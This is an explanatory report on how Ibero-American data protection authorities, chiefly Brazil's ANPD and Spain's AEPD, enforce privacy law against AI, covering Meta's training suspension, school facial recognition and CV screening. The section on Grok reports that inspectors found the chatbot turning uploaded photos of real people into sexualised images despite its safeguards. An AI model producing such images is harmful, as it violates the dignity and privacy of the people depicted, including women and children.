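# How the member authorities of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network enforce data protection law against AI

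## What is the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, and what can it do about AI?

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network, usually known by its Spanish initials, RIPD (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos), is a voluntary forum of data protection authorities from Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. These authorities are public bodies that supervise how companies and governments use personal data. Digital Watch's *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos* lists the network's two main aims as steadily exchanging information between members and promoting laws that protect personal data while letting it move between countries.

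The network cannot investigate a company, give it an order or fine it. Only its members can do that, each in its own country and under its own law. A developer that trains one model on posts by Colombians, Brazilians and Spaniards therefore answers to three regulators with three sets of powers.

The idea for the network came out of a June 2003 meeting in La Antigua, Guatemala, attended by representatives of 14 countries. Heads of state and government backed it at their summit in Bolivia that November, according to the preamble of RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026), the network's general Standards. Spain's authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), holds the permanent secretariat. In May 2025 the members chose Brazil's authority, the ANPD, as president and gave Argentina, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay two-year seats on the executive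 committee, according to a note by the Argentine law firm Marval, *Ibero-American Data Protection Network XXII Meeting*. If the presidency also runs for two years, the ANPD keeps it until 2027. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, names Iagê Zendron Miola as the ANPD's interim head in November 2026.

Not every country in the region has a data protection law, according to the preamble, and some that have one went a long time without a dedicated regulator. Chile, for example, passed its law in 1999 but did not provide for a specialised agency until a reform in December 2024. The new rules are due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

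### Why data protection law reaches AI

The members enforce general data protection laws, many of which predate ChatGPT. These laws apply to AI because they define personal data and processing broadly. The definitions in RIPD's general Standards are typical. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person, in any form, including photographs and sound. Processing is any operation on such data, such as collecting, storing or using them. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and the processor is a contractor that processes them on the controller's behalf.

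On these definitions, a company that copies millions of web pages into a training set is processing the personal data of everyone whose name, face or posts appear there, even if it has no interest in any of them individually. It needs a legal basis, meaning a ground in law, for doing so. Consent is the most familiar, but a developer that scrapes the web has no practical way of asking everyone, so the dispute is usually about whether it can rely on legitimate interest, which does not require consent.

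The general Standards attach three conditions to using legitimate interest as a basis for processing personal data. The interest must be lawful and relate to real activities, so a hypothetical future product does not qualify. There must be no reasonable alternative that works equally well and intrudes less. The controller must also weigh its interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned, with special care if they are children. Public bodies cannot use this basis when carrying out their functions.

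A controller that collected data for one purpose may use it for another only if the two purposes are compatible. The general Standards expressly apply this test to the reuse of data for training, adjusting or improving AI systems. A controller cannot rely on compatibility if its original legal basis was consent. For example, a photo-sharing service whose users consented to it hosting their pictures would need a new legal basis before training an image model on those pictures.

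The law also covers a system's outputs. A credit score, a guess about someone's health and a chatbot's answer about a named person are all information about a person, and the controller must take care that they are accurate. Under standard 19, the controller must have mechanisms to prevent or reduce manifestly false or misleading results, and must periodically check how reliable the system's inferences are. This is demanding for language models, which can produce fluent but false statements about real people.

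If a system rejects a loan or job application without meaningful human involvement, data protection law also typically gives the applicant a right to object to being judged that way, whatever technology the system uses. This part of the law predates modern AI and needed the least reinterpretation to cover it.

The general Standards also recommend that national laws cover foreign companies that offer goods or services to residents of the region or monitor their behaviour there. In principle, most large AI developers would fall under that clause.

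### What an authority can do

Guidance is the mildest tool. In February 2026 the AEPD published *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos*, an 81-page document on AI agents, which it defines as AI systems that use language models to achieve a goal. Such guidance helps companies understand how the authority interprets the law, but it doesn't decide cases.

A warning goes to one organisation. In Spain, it is a formal notice that a planned use of data is likely to break the law, and the authority can send it before anyone is harmed. The AEPD announced in *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026) that it had sent one to a company considering an AI tool to screen and evaluate CVs.

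A preventive measure is an urgent order that applies while an investigation is open. Brazil's authority used one in 2024 to stop Meta from training its AI on Brazilians' personal data. This may be the most useful of the four powers for AI, because an investigation can take years and there is no easy way to remove one person's data from a trained model.

The last tool is the fine. In August 2026, the ANPD fined TikTok 153.7 million reais, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also committed to a compliance plan (ANPD, 2026). The agency presented the case as one about the data of children and adolescents, not AI, so here it mainly shows how large a penalty a member can impose.

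Not every member has all four tools in the same form. Standard 42 of RIPD's general Standards is a template for countries that want to fill the gaps. Under it, a national law should let the country's authority investigate, order provisional measures, issue decisions, penalise violations and make rules. Standard 43 adds that the law should fix a maximum fine and objective criteria for setting it, but suggests no figure.

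An authority may also get to see a system before its launch. Under standard 41, a controller planning a high-risk use of AI must first write an impact assessment, which analyzes the dangers to people's rights and the measures against them. If the danger would remain high without suitable measures, the controller must consult the authority before starting.

### The network's texts on AI

The network began writing about AI more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. On 21 June 2019, its members approved two documents in Naucalpan de Juárez, Mexico. The longer one, the Specific Guidelines by RIPD (2019), went through a public consultation first. It applies the principles and rights in RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017), the first edition of the general Standards, to AI projects. The other, the General Recommendations, makes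 ten points, which JD Supra summarised in English. Among other things, it advises developers to comply with local law, carry out an impact assessment, build in privacy from the design stage, ensure the quality of their data and use anonymisation tools. The advice is sensible, but so general that a company could sincerely claim to follow all ten points while scraping the whole web.

The revision of the general Standards, which the members approved in Cartagena, Colombia, on 26 May 2026, is much more specific. LegalToday's *La Red Iberoamericana actualiza el marco común de privacidad* (2026) highlights AI, automated decisions, bias and neurodata (data about a person's brain activity) among the additions. One new sentence provides that using AI does not by itself justify massive or indiscriminate collection of personal data. Another requires controllers to tell people what part an AI system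 plays in a decision, how automated the process is, which main variables it uses and what its relevant limitations are.

The boldest addition is standard 28.3, in which RIPD makes the right to object unconditional when a controller relies on legitimate interest to develop or operate an AI system. Normally, a person who objects to a use of data based on legitimate interest has to give reasons related to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The standard's wording closely resembles a clause in the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

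This right may not deliver much. The second paragraph of 28.3 requires only "reasonable" measures to make it effective, and allows for cases where deleting the data, or ceasing to use them, is not technically or materially viable. A trained model is the obvious example. A person could therefore object without meeting any conditions and still have their data remain in use. Lorenzo Cotino, the president of the AEPD, had raised this problem a few months earlier when speaking about the right to object in AI generally. He compared proclaiming the right without the means to carry it out to fitting a tap and expecting water where there are no pipes, as reported by APEP·IA (2026), a Spanish association of privacy professionals.

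Standard 29, on automated decisions, is stronger than the GDPR's equivalent in one respect. The GDPR's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which encourages companies to add a person who simply approves the result. Standard 29 covers decisions based "exclusively or essentially" on automated processing. It also defines human intervention, requiring that the reviewer be able to understand the main grounds for the system's result, assess it critically and depart from it with reasons.

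But people have the right to that reviewer, to an explanation and to contest the decision only where the automated decision is based on a contract or their consent. The text provides no such safeguards for the third exception, which covers decisions authorised by national law, whereas the GDPR requires the authorising law to include suitable safeguards. Decisions by the state, such as those on benefits, are the most likely to fall under this exception.

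The revision also appears rushed. Two consecutive standards are headed "purpose principle", though the second is about collecting no more data than necessary, and the right to take one's data to another provider is headed "right to object".

#### What "guiding directives" means

The drafters framed the general Standards as *directrices orientadoras*, or guiding directives. A *directriz* in this sense is much closer to a guideline than to an EU directive, which obliges member states to achieve a result. The Standards' stated purpose is to guide legislators who are writing or modernising a law, and Marval's *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* describes them as a non-binding reference framework. The authorities adopted them at their annual meeting, although the preamble is worded like a treaty in which "the Ibero-American States" "have agreed" to adopt the text.

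Nobody can be fined for breaching standard 28.3. An authority could cite it to support its reading of a vague national provision, but a court could ignore the citation. The standard would bind companies only if a parliament copied it into law. In Spain and Portugal, the GDPR applies regardless of what the network approves.

The same limit applies to the general Standards' provisions on the authorities themselves. RIPD sets out a fairly complete list of these in standard 42. An authority should have full autonomy and take instructions from no one. Its leaders should be experts, chosen on merit through a transparent procedure, and the government should be able to remove them only for serious causes set out in law or if they no longer meet the conditions for the post. Only courts should review the authority's decisions. The authority should have a public budget and choose its own staff.

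An exception allows a country to settle for "functionally effective" autonomy where the highest degree of autonomy is not feasible. It does not specify who decides what is feasible, but presumably the government that would have to give up control does. Mexico had dissolved INAI, its autonomous authority, the year before.

#### The AI Standards of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the AEPD announced that the network had unanimously approved a separate set of Standards on the use of personal data in AI systems. In *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros* (2026), the agency describes them as the first international instrument to deal with the subject comprehensively, in articles like those of a law. The claim to be first depends on the word "comprehensively", because the network's 2019 guidelines covered the same ground in a looser form.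 The new Standards are written like legislation but come from the same voluntary forum, so they bind companies no more than the general Standards do.

Under its rule on training data, public availability does not on its own authorise anyone to use personal data to train an AI system. This fits the general Standards, which list nine legal bases for processing and do not include public availability among them. Under the Standards, public availability matters only for sensitive data such as health or religion, where the ban on processing has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. A developer can still argue that it has a legitimate interest in scraping public posts, but the fact that the posts are public is not enough to establish that interest.

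Some national laws are more permissive than the network's text. Argentina's data protection law, Law 25.326, does not require consent when data come from sources with unrestricted public access. Where such a law conflicts with the network's text, the law prevails.

The AI Standards also specify how to protect inferred data, which is information a system deduces about people that they didn't supply. For example, a shop's model might infer from purchases that a customer is pregnant or ill. The general Standards of May already required safeguards for the quality, relevance and proportionality of such inferences, but excluded them from the right to take one's data elsewhere. The AI Standards of November cover inferred data separately. It is probably the area that most needed a dedicated instrument, because older laws focus on data that somebody collected.

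People should be able to find out whether an AI system has used their data. A bank can check this for a scoring model by looking up a record, but the developer of a large language model would have to search its training data for one person, who may share a name with thousands of others. People should also be able to challenge automated decisions and demand real human intervention. The general Standards limit these rights to decisions based on a contract or consent, but the AEPD's summary includes no such limit. If the articles follow the summary, they extend these rights to decisions by the state.

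There are also specific guidelines for generative AI, agents, biometrics, emotion recognition and neurodata. Agents pose a greater risk than chatbots of reusing personal data out of context, because they carry out tasks across several services and may keep a memory between them. A medical detail someone gave while booking an appointment could resurface when the agent fills in an insurance form. In the remarks that APEP·IA reported, Cotino had singled out memory and traceability as the emerging risks of agentic AI.

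### The joint action on ChatGPT

The network mostly produces common texts. It has tried once to coordinate enforcement against an AI company. In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the network, which then had 16 authorities, announced a coordinated action on the service. In an undated presentation, the network calls this its first cooperative action on legal compliance.

The authorities' concerns covered most of the law described above. They questioned OpenAI's legal basis for processing personal data, the information it gave users, and whether people could exercise their rights. They worried that the company might pass data to third parties without consent, that it had no age checks to keep children out, and that its security might be inadequate. They also warned that answers could be inaccurate.

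After the network's announcement, Colombia's national regulator, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), opened an investigation. Spain's AEPD had already opened its own in April, so at least that investigation did not result from the joint action. Coordination could mean little more than parallel inquiries and shared information, because no member could lend another its legal powers.

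The network appears never to have published a joint finding, and the same RIPD presentation lists the action as still in progress. Neither the Colombian nor the Spanish investigation seems to have led to a published decision against OpenAI. Outside the network, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024, which the company said it would appeal, and Canada's investigation concluded in 2026.

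## How did Brazil stop Meta from training AI on personal data, and what has it done since?

In July 2024 Brazil's authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' personal data. It lifted the order eight weeks later, once Meta had agreed to notify people and make it easier for them to refuse. The ANPD was applying Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados), which it has since used against sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and against facial recognition in schools in the southern state of Paraná.

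### Meta's new privacy policy

*O caso ANPD v. Meta*, by Lima and Augustini, traces the case to 22 May 2024, when Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide. The new policy let the company train its generative AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos, videos and captions, but not on private messages. It also affected people without accounts. *AI and Personal Data*, a briefing by the Brazilian law firm Azevedo Sette, quotes a clause that let Meta process information about anyone who appeared in a user's photo or was mentioned in a user's caption.

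Meta told its European users about the change in early June. It paused the plan in Europe on 14 June because Ireland's data protection authority had objected. It went ahead in Brazil, where the policy took effect on 26 June. The consumer group Idec (2024) complained the same day.

On 2 July the ANPD issued a preventive measure suspending the AI training and the part of Meta's policy that covered it. Meta had five working days to prove it had complied, and would owe 50,000 reais for each day it failed to. According to Congresso em Foco, Miriam Wimmer, the director in charge of the case, said she had taken the figure from rulings by one of Brazil's highest courts in other cases involving Meta. A year of fines would have come to about 18 million reais, which is trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the money probably wasn't why Meta cooperated.

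### The four suspected breaches

Wimmer set out the reasons in Vote 11/2024, which the ANPD's board adopted. The most important was that Meta would probably process sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, political opinion or sexual life, without a valid legal basis. Wimmer reasoned that ordinary photos, videos and posts can reveal all of these things. Meta relied on legitimate interest, which the LGPD does not accept for sensitive data. Article 11 requires consent or one of a short list of other grounds.

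Wimmer also doubted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest for the rest of the data. Under Article 10, a company that relies on it must respect people's legitimate expectations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the ANPD argued that people could not reasonably have expected Meta to train a model on their posts, because they had shared them mainly to keep in touch with friends and family, in some cases long before the policy changed.

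A company can address the problem of users' expectations by telling them in advance that it will train on their data, at least for what they post from then on. The argument about sensitive data is much harder to answer, because any large collection of personal photos will include some taken in churches, at protests or in hospital beds. If Wimmer was right, a developer could hardly rely on legitimate interest to train a model on data from a social network.

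The second suspected breach was a lack of information. Meta had notified its European users by email and in the app, but Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting the company's privacy centre, where people without an account had even less reason to look.

Objecting was also harder in Brazil than in Europe. According to the vote, it took eight steps in Brazil and three clicks in Europe. On Instagram, according to Lima and Augustini, a user had to go through two menus, the full privacy policy and a page of "other policies and articles" to reach a form, and then explain why they objected. In its 2021 review of WhatsApp's privacy policy, the ANPD had already recommended that Meta make it easier for people to exercise their rights.

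The last suspected breach was of Article 14 of the LGPD, which requires anyone who processes children's data to act in their best interest. Meta had not explained how AI training would benefit children or how it would reduce the risks to them, although in Europe it had announced that it would leave their data out. Lima and Augustini read the law as requiring a parent's specific consent. The Future of Privacy Forum says a company can rely on legitimate interest for children's data if it documents how it weighed that interest against the child's. The second reading fits the ANPD's own guidelines better, because they explain how to weigh the two interests, which would be pointless if consent were always required.

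#### Why the ANPD did not wait

Wimmer wrote of "strong indications" that legitimate interest did not cover the training, but the board had not found Meta guilty of any violation. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024) quotes the passage and praises the order.

*A ANPD e a Governança em Rede* (Tonin, Cella and Stafforti, 2024) sets out the rules that allowed the ANPD to act this early. Brazil's law on administrative procedure lets a public body take precautions without first hearing the other side if a risk is imminent. The ANPD's internal rules let its directors order any measure essential to avoid serious harm that would be irreparable or hard to repair. The board considered that Meta's plan met this test, partly because of its scale, as Facebook alone had 102 million active users in Brazil.

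The ANPD seems to have been right not to wait for a final decision. Meta would have trained its models in the meantime, and a later order could have done little about the data already in them.

### How Meta got the ban lifted

Meta said it was disappointed and called the order a setback for innovation and competition in AI. It had said much the same about Europe in June. Wimmer answered that the agency did not want to prevent innovation, but that it could not come "at any cost".

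Meta then asked the board to reconsider, but the board refused on 10 July because Meta had described the safeguards it intended to adopt without giving a date for them or showing that any were in place. The board gave Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped, accepting that confirming this by the original deadline was not technically feasible. Meta also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil while it negotiated, according to Technews Exclusive's *Meta Halts AI Use in Brazil Following Data Protection Authority's Ban*, a newsletter item based on a Reuters report. The order covered training, so withdrawing the tools seems to have been Meta's own choice.

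On 30 August the board approved a compliance plan and lifted the suspension. Meta had to notify users by email and in the app at least 30 days before it began using their data. It also had to explain the training more clearly in its privacy policy and offer an objection form that took fewer clicks and was open to people without an account. It promised to pseudonymise the data (replace names and other direct identifiers) in the early stage of training, and to guard against attempts to re-identify people. Meta still could not use data from under-18s.

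Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). After the 30 days' notice, it could have resumed training in early October at the earliest.

### What the order left undecided

In two months, and without imposing a penalty, the ANPD got Brazilians roughly what Meta had offered Europeans in June, a direct notice and a simpler way to refuse. This was a real improvement, but a right to object only protects people who read the notice and act on it.

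The board expressly left open whether legitimate interest can support AI training, but it let Meta resume on that basis, with the same kinds of photos and posts. The plan dealt with people's expectations, the lack of information and the eight steps, but did much less about sensitive data. Pseudonymisation lowers the risk to people, but it is not one of the grounds on which Article 11 allows a company to use such data. Either Wimmer's reading of Article 11 in July was too broad, or the ANPD allowed Meta to train on some sensitive data without a valid basis, and the August decision did not settle which.

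It is also unclear whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data before the suspension and, if so, what would happen to that data.

The protection for children may also have a gap. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, describes Meta's promise as covering data from the *accounts* of under-18s. Read literally, that would not protect a child's photo on a parent's account, and Lima and Augustini had warned about parents posting their children's pictures. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the promise more broadly, as covering the data of anyone under 18, but adds that the decision gives no details of how Meta would carry it out.

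The underlying inspection continued after the ban ended. It is unclear whether the ANPD has since closed it, and it appears to have produced no final ruling on legitimate interest. The agency has meanwhile consulted the public on AI, and the first of the 15 questions in its summary of the replies (ANPD, 2026) is how to reconcile training, which often needs very large amounts of personal data, with the principle that a controller should use no more than necessary. The network's AI Standards of November 2026 don't answer the question about legitimate interest either, since they only rule out public availability as a sufficient ground.

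### Sexual images made with Grok

After the Meta case, which was about training data, the ANPD's next big AI case was about the images a model produced. In January 2026 the federal deputy Erika Hilton complained that people were using Grok to turn photos of real women and children into sexual images, which anyone on X could see. Idec, the children's rights group Instituto Alana and an office of the Brazilian presidency filed similar complaints.

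The agency's inspectors had already begun testing the tool themselves, and they describe the results in a technical note dated 20 January (ANPD, 2026). Between 9 and 16 January they tried free versions of Grok on two websites, using photos of a colleague and no images of children. When they asked for nude pictures of a particular person without supplying a photo, Grok produced blurred pictures, blocked the download and refused to remove the blur. When they uploaded real photos, it changed the person's clothes and put the person in an intimate, sexualised setting.

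The test was small, and the inspectors did not report how often the tool complied, but it showed that the safeguards could fail on an ordinary request. In a separate inspection about training Grok on X users' data, X had told the ANPD that its safety team considered the general risks minimal. The measures X described in that inspection covered only text, because Grok could not yet generate video or audio when the agency asked.

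The inspectors treated a synthetic image of an identifiable person as that person's personal data, even though the scene never happened. Generating the image is therefore processing, and X needs a legal basis for it. If the system uses biometric data to generate it, the stricter rules on sensitive data apply. On this view, data protection law covers every deepfake of a real person, not only those made with Grok, whether or not a separate law bans it.

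The inspectors accepted that the idea for such images comes from users, who write the requests, but held X responsible because it had deliberately built the function into its platform. X's terms of use forbid such images, but the inspectors counted this against the company, because the ban on non-consensual nudity had led people to expect that X's own tools would not produce it from their photos.

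The inspectors proposed opening a formal inspection and looking into joint action with other public bodies. If joint action was not possible, they wanted the ANPD to order X to block such images immediately in every version of Grok. By then, AI was one of the agency's four enforcement themes for 2026 and 2027.

On 23 February 2026, data protection authorities from around the world issued the *Comunicado conjunto sobre las imágenes generadas por IA* (2026), a joint statement on the same problem. They did not name Grok or X, but they called on developers to prevent non-consensual intimate images, be open about what their systems can do, remove such content quickly on request and protect children better. As for their own actions, they said only that they aspired to share information about their approaches, so the statement creates no new obligations for X.

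A working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of privacy authorities, coordinated the statement. The Ibero-American network did not coordinate it, but many authorities from its region signed. They include all five members of the network's executive committee (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay) and the national authorities of Andorra, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama and Portugal. Spain's AEPD is not on the list of signatories, but the Catalan and Basque authorities are, as is the European Data Protection Board, of which the AEPD is a member.

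### Facial recognition in Paraná's schools

The ANPD used a preventive measure again on 6 August 2026, this time against the state government of Paraná, whose education department was taking attendance by facial recognition. Schools registered each pupil with three photos, and teachers then photographed the whole class so that software could identify who was there. According to the state's 2021 figures, the project involved 2,136 schools and about a million pupils. SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026) reports that the state could have ended up storing 14 years of biometric data on each child.

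*Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) describes the 52-page technical note behind the order. The inspectors found five groups of irregularities, including an inadequate legal basis, poor evidence of security and obstruction of the inspection. The department's legal basis for the system was a resolution it had issued itself, which the ANPD considered insufficient for collecting children's biometric data.

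The department argued that the system saved teachers time, but produced no study to prove it. Its own resolution also let teachers take attendance by hand when the technology or the internet failed. This makes it very hard to argue that the facial recognition was necessary.

The ANPD has since opened a sanction proceeding, and the state has until 15 December 2026 to file its defence. Article 52 of the LGPD bars the agency from fining public bodies, but the agency can order them to delete data.

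The state says the school attendance system had been permanent since May 2023, so it ran for more than three years before the ANPD stopped it. Meta's policy had been in force for six days when the ANPD stopped it. One likely reason for the difference is that Meta announced its change worldwide, while a school attendance system can spread without many people outside the state noticing.

### Can the agency keep up?

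In September 2025 Brazil's government turned the ANPD from an authority into a regulatory agency. The ANPD has also taken on new duties, including supervising compliance with a law on children's online safety and two 2026 decrees on the duties of internet platforms. Its staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026). But 359 of those 412 are on loan from other public bodies or on temporary contracts, so the agency could lose much of the expertise it is building.

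The ANPD's fine of 153.7 million reais against TikTok in August 2026 is the best evidence that the agency can finish a large case against a technology company. The fine equals more than eight years of the daily fine that the agency threatened to impose on Meta. The ANPD found five violations, including that TikTok had no valid legal basis for processing the data of children, registered or not. It ordered TikTok to delete the data it had collected unlawfully. The case took about two more years after the inspectors' technical note of 2024, and ByteDance could still appeal to the board when the agency announced the fine.

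The ANPD opened 36 sanction proceedings between November 2020 and October 2026 and finished eight, leaving 78% open. Queiroz, who took these numbers from the agency's own six-year report, sees a wide gap between the agency's growth and its results.

The backlog is newer than the 78% suggests. Of the 36 proceedings, 21 came from a single check on whether organisations had appointed a data protection officer and given the public a way to contact them. TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026) reported on 25 June that the agency was still considering whether to open 21 proceedings, apparently the same ones. If so, they were at most about four months old when the agency counted them. If none of the 21 had finished, the ANPD had closed eight of its other 15 cases, just over half, though eight is still few for six years.

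The agency says it prefers to guide organisations and correct problems before it punishes anyone, an approach it calls responsive. The count of sanctions leaves out successes such as the 27 of 56 organisations that complied in full in the same check, and the changes Meta made in 2024. Queiroz accepts that this approach can work without fines, but argues that the agency needs to show how many organisations corrected their practices. For Meta, that would mean publishing evidence that children's data has stayed out of its training.

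The ANPD is also slow to write rules. By October 2026, it had completed or closed two of the 19 items on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. The rules on AI and on biometric data were still in progress.

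## What has Spain's authority done about AI, and how does EU law shape its role?

Spain's authority, the AEPD, has mostly dealt with how Spanish employers, town councils and airports use AI. It appears never to have ordered an AI developer to stop training a model, as Brazil's ANPD did with Meta. The main reason is EU law, which usually puts another country's authority in charge of supervising the largest technology companies.

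### The GDPR and the AI Act

The AEPD enforces the GDPR, under which the maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main European establishment leads the case. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision, but they can't normally issue their own. Meta and OpenAI both have their European base in Ireland, so Ireland's authority dealt with Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts. The AEPD opened its own investigation into ChatGPT in 2023, before OpenAI had set up in Ireland, but Ireland's authority would lead such a case today.

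The EU's AI Act works more like a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as tools that screen job applicants. Its main Spanish supervisor is a separate agency, AESIA (Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial). Spain set up AESIA before the EU adopted the Act, so the agency's statute, which the official gazette BOE (2023) published in September 2023, cites a duty in the European Commission's proposal.

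A tool that scores CVs comes under both laws. The AEPD can ask whether the employer may use applicants' data this way and what it has told the applicants. Under the AI Act, a supervisor would ask, for example, whether the tool has proper technical documentation and whether its design allows a person to oversee it.

### Which AI Act tasks does the AEPD have?

So far the AEPD can use penalties to enforce almost none of its AI Act tasks. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and the AEPD can already act against a banned system that uses personal data, but only for breaching the GDPR. *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, explains that under Spanish law a statute must define offences and their penalties before any authority can impose those penalties. The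 ministry's bill would do this, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.

Under the bill in the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the AEPD would supervise AI for border management and for biometric identification and categorisation, which means recognising people or sorting them into groups by their physical traits. The judiciary's governing council would supervise AI in the justice system. Sectoral regulators would supervise AI in the products they already oversee, such as toys and medical devices, and AESIA would supervise most other AI, including in employment. The AEPD would cover border management because the AI Act requires an especially independent supervisor there, and biometrics because of its expertise. Government slides from La Moncloa (2026) also make the AEPD responsible for supervising some of the banned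 systems.

An employer using face recognition to clock staff in could then face the AEPD under both the GDPR and the AI Act, while one using a CV tool would face the AEPD under the GDPR and AESIA under the AI Act. Jove Villares (2025) examined an earlier draft of the bill for such overlaps and concluded that they would need coordination. The AEPD's legal report on the draft lists a joint committee of the supervisors as the means of coordination. The government calls AESIA the "referee" in its slides, which may be awkward for a data protection authority whose independence EU law guarantees.

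The bill does not appear to have become law. The period for amendments ended on 30 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI*. Bills in Spain lapse when parliament is dissolved, so an election before the final vote would force the next government to start again.

The EU has also been postponing the rules that the AEPD would enforce. The Council of the EU says the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. By March 2026, both the Council and the European Parliament favoured moving the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor. Border and biometric systems fall under the first date. Under the proposed dates, the AEPD would have no high-risk rules to enforce until December 2027, even if Spain passed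 its law before then.

As part of the same reform, the EU agreed on 7 May 2026 to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, an issue that also arose in Brazil's Grok case. Spain had pushed for the ban after the Grok scandal. The Spanish bill lets the cabinet decide later who supervises newly banned systems, so the AEPD may or may not get this task.

The AI Act reserves the supervision of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for the European Commission, so no Spanish authority will supervise them. Both laws therefore leave the AEPD mainly to supervise the organisations that use AI in Spain.

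### Spain's AI sandbox

Royal Decree 817/2023 created a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test their systems against legal requirements. According to GLACIS's *Spain’s Implementation Status*, it has been in force since 10 November 2023 and is the first in Europe. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so the decree let companies practise complying with the proposed law.

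The digital ministry ran the sandbox, not the AEPD or AESIA. It chose 12 high-risk systems from applicants in April 2025. The main public product is 16 guides that AESIA published in December 2025, with templates for managing risks and writing technical documentation. They should help companies that did not take part, although AESIA has said it may revise them once the EU's postponement is final. The ministry does not seem to have published how the individual systems performed, so it is hard to tell whether the sandbox made any of them safer.

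It is also unclear what the AEPD contributed. Its role should be more definite in the next version, because the bill would have AESIA run a permanent national sandbox and require authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part. Brazil's ANPD has its own sandbox, on algorithmic transparency, but it does not appear to have reported results that could be compared with Spain's.

### A warning about CV screening

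The company that the AEPD warned in September 2026 planned to use AI to assess applications for jobs and internal moves. The tool would analyse CVs, score them and possibly rank the candidates. The company had told its staff about the tool but had not switched it on.

The agency did not object to using AI in recruitment, which it said could make the process better and more efficient, but it was concerned that the company might start without the necessary safeguards. It told the company to assess the risks to applicants and employees and, if they could be high, to complete an impact assessment before starting. The company also had to explain clearly what the tool does and what part the score plays. *Qué exige la AEPD antes de usar IA para cribar candidaturas* (Sáenz, 2026) adds verifiable audits to the list.

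The company had told the AEPD that a person would make the final decision. The agency answered that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach their own decision (reproduced in El Derecho's *La AEPD recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en análisis de CV*, 2026). A recruiter with 400 applications and a ranked list will probably read only the top 20, so the other 380 applicants will get no human review.

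This matters because the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions may not apply if a person really decides. The AEPD did not settle that question, since the answer depends on how the company uses the tool in practice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the rule broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a CV score that in effect determines who gets an interview could count as one. The broader wording of the network's general Standards would make this argument easier.

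Since 5 October 2026, Royal Decree 723/2026 has required employers to tell each worker in writing about automated systems. If a system helps decide matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, employers must also explain its criteria and rules. Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*, reports that existing staff can ask for this information and that the company then has 30 working days to provide it. The decree covers only people with an employment relationship, so an outside applicant whom a hiring tool ranks last has to rely on the GDPR.

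### Two warnings about AI cameras

On 6 October 2026, the AEPD (2026) announced warnings to two town councils planning AI video surveillance. One project included face detection or recognition. The other would detect people and vehicles, and let staff search for a person by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or by uploading a photo.

Although the second project does not depend on face recognition, it could let police follow one person from camera to camera across a town by searching for, say, a woman with short hair and a red coat. A photo would make that easier still. With ordinary cameras, following someone is slow enough that police do it only when they have a reason to.

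The AEPD again said that the law does not prohibit the technology, but that a council cannot justify using a function merely because the product offers it. The council needs a specific purpose, and must show that the function is necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it. The AEPD wants councils to do this before they choose and buy a system. This is sensible, because a council that has already paid for face recognition has a strong incentive to find a use for it.

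The AEPD has less power over councils than over companies, because Spanish data protection law does not let it fine public administrations. It can declare that a council has broken the law and order it to stop. A warning before the purchase may therefore be the easiest way to influence a council. The agency does not seem to have reported whether either council, or the company with the CV tool, changed its plans.

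Spain's authority can punish a company that skips the preparatory work. In 2025 it fined Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, just over 10 million euros for breaching the GDPR's rule on impact assessments in a case about face recognition at boarding. According to BDO, a consultancy, this was the largest of the fines the agency issued in 325 cases that year, and it reflects a growing emphasis on duties that apply at the design stage. The same figures show that the average time to complete a proceeding rose by 45%, a sign of strain.

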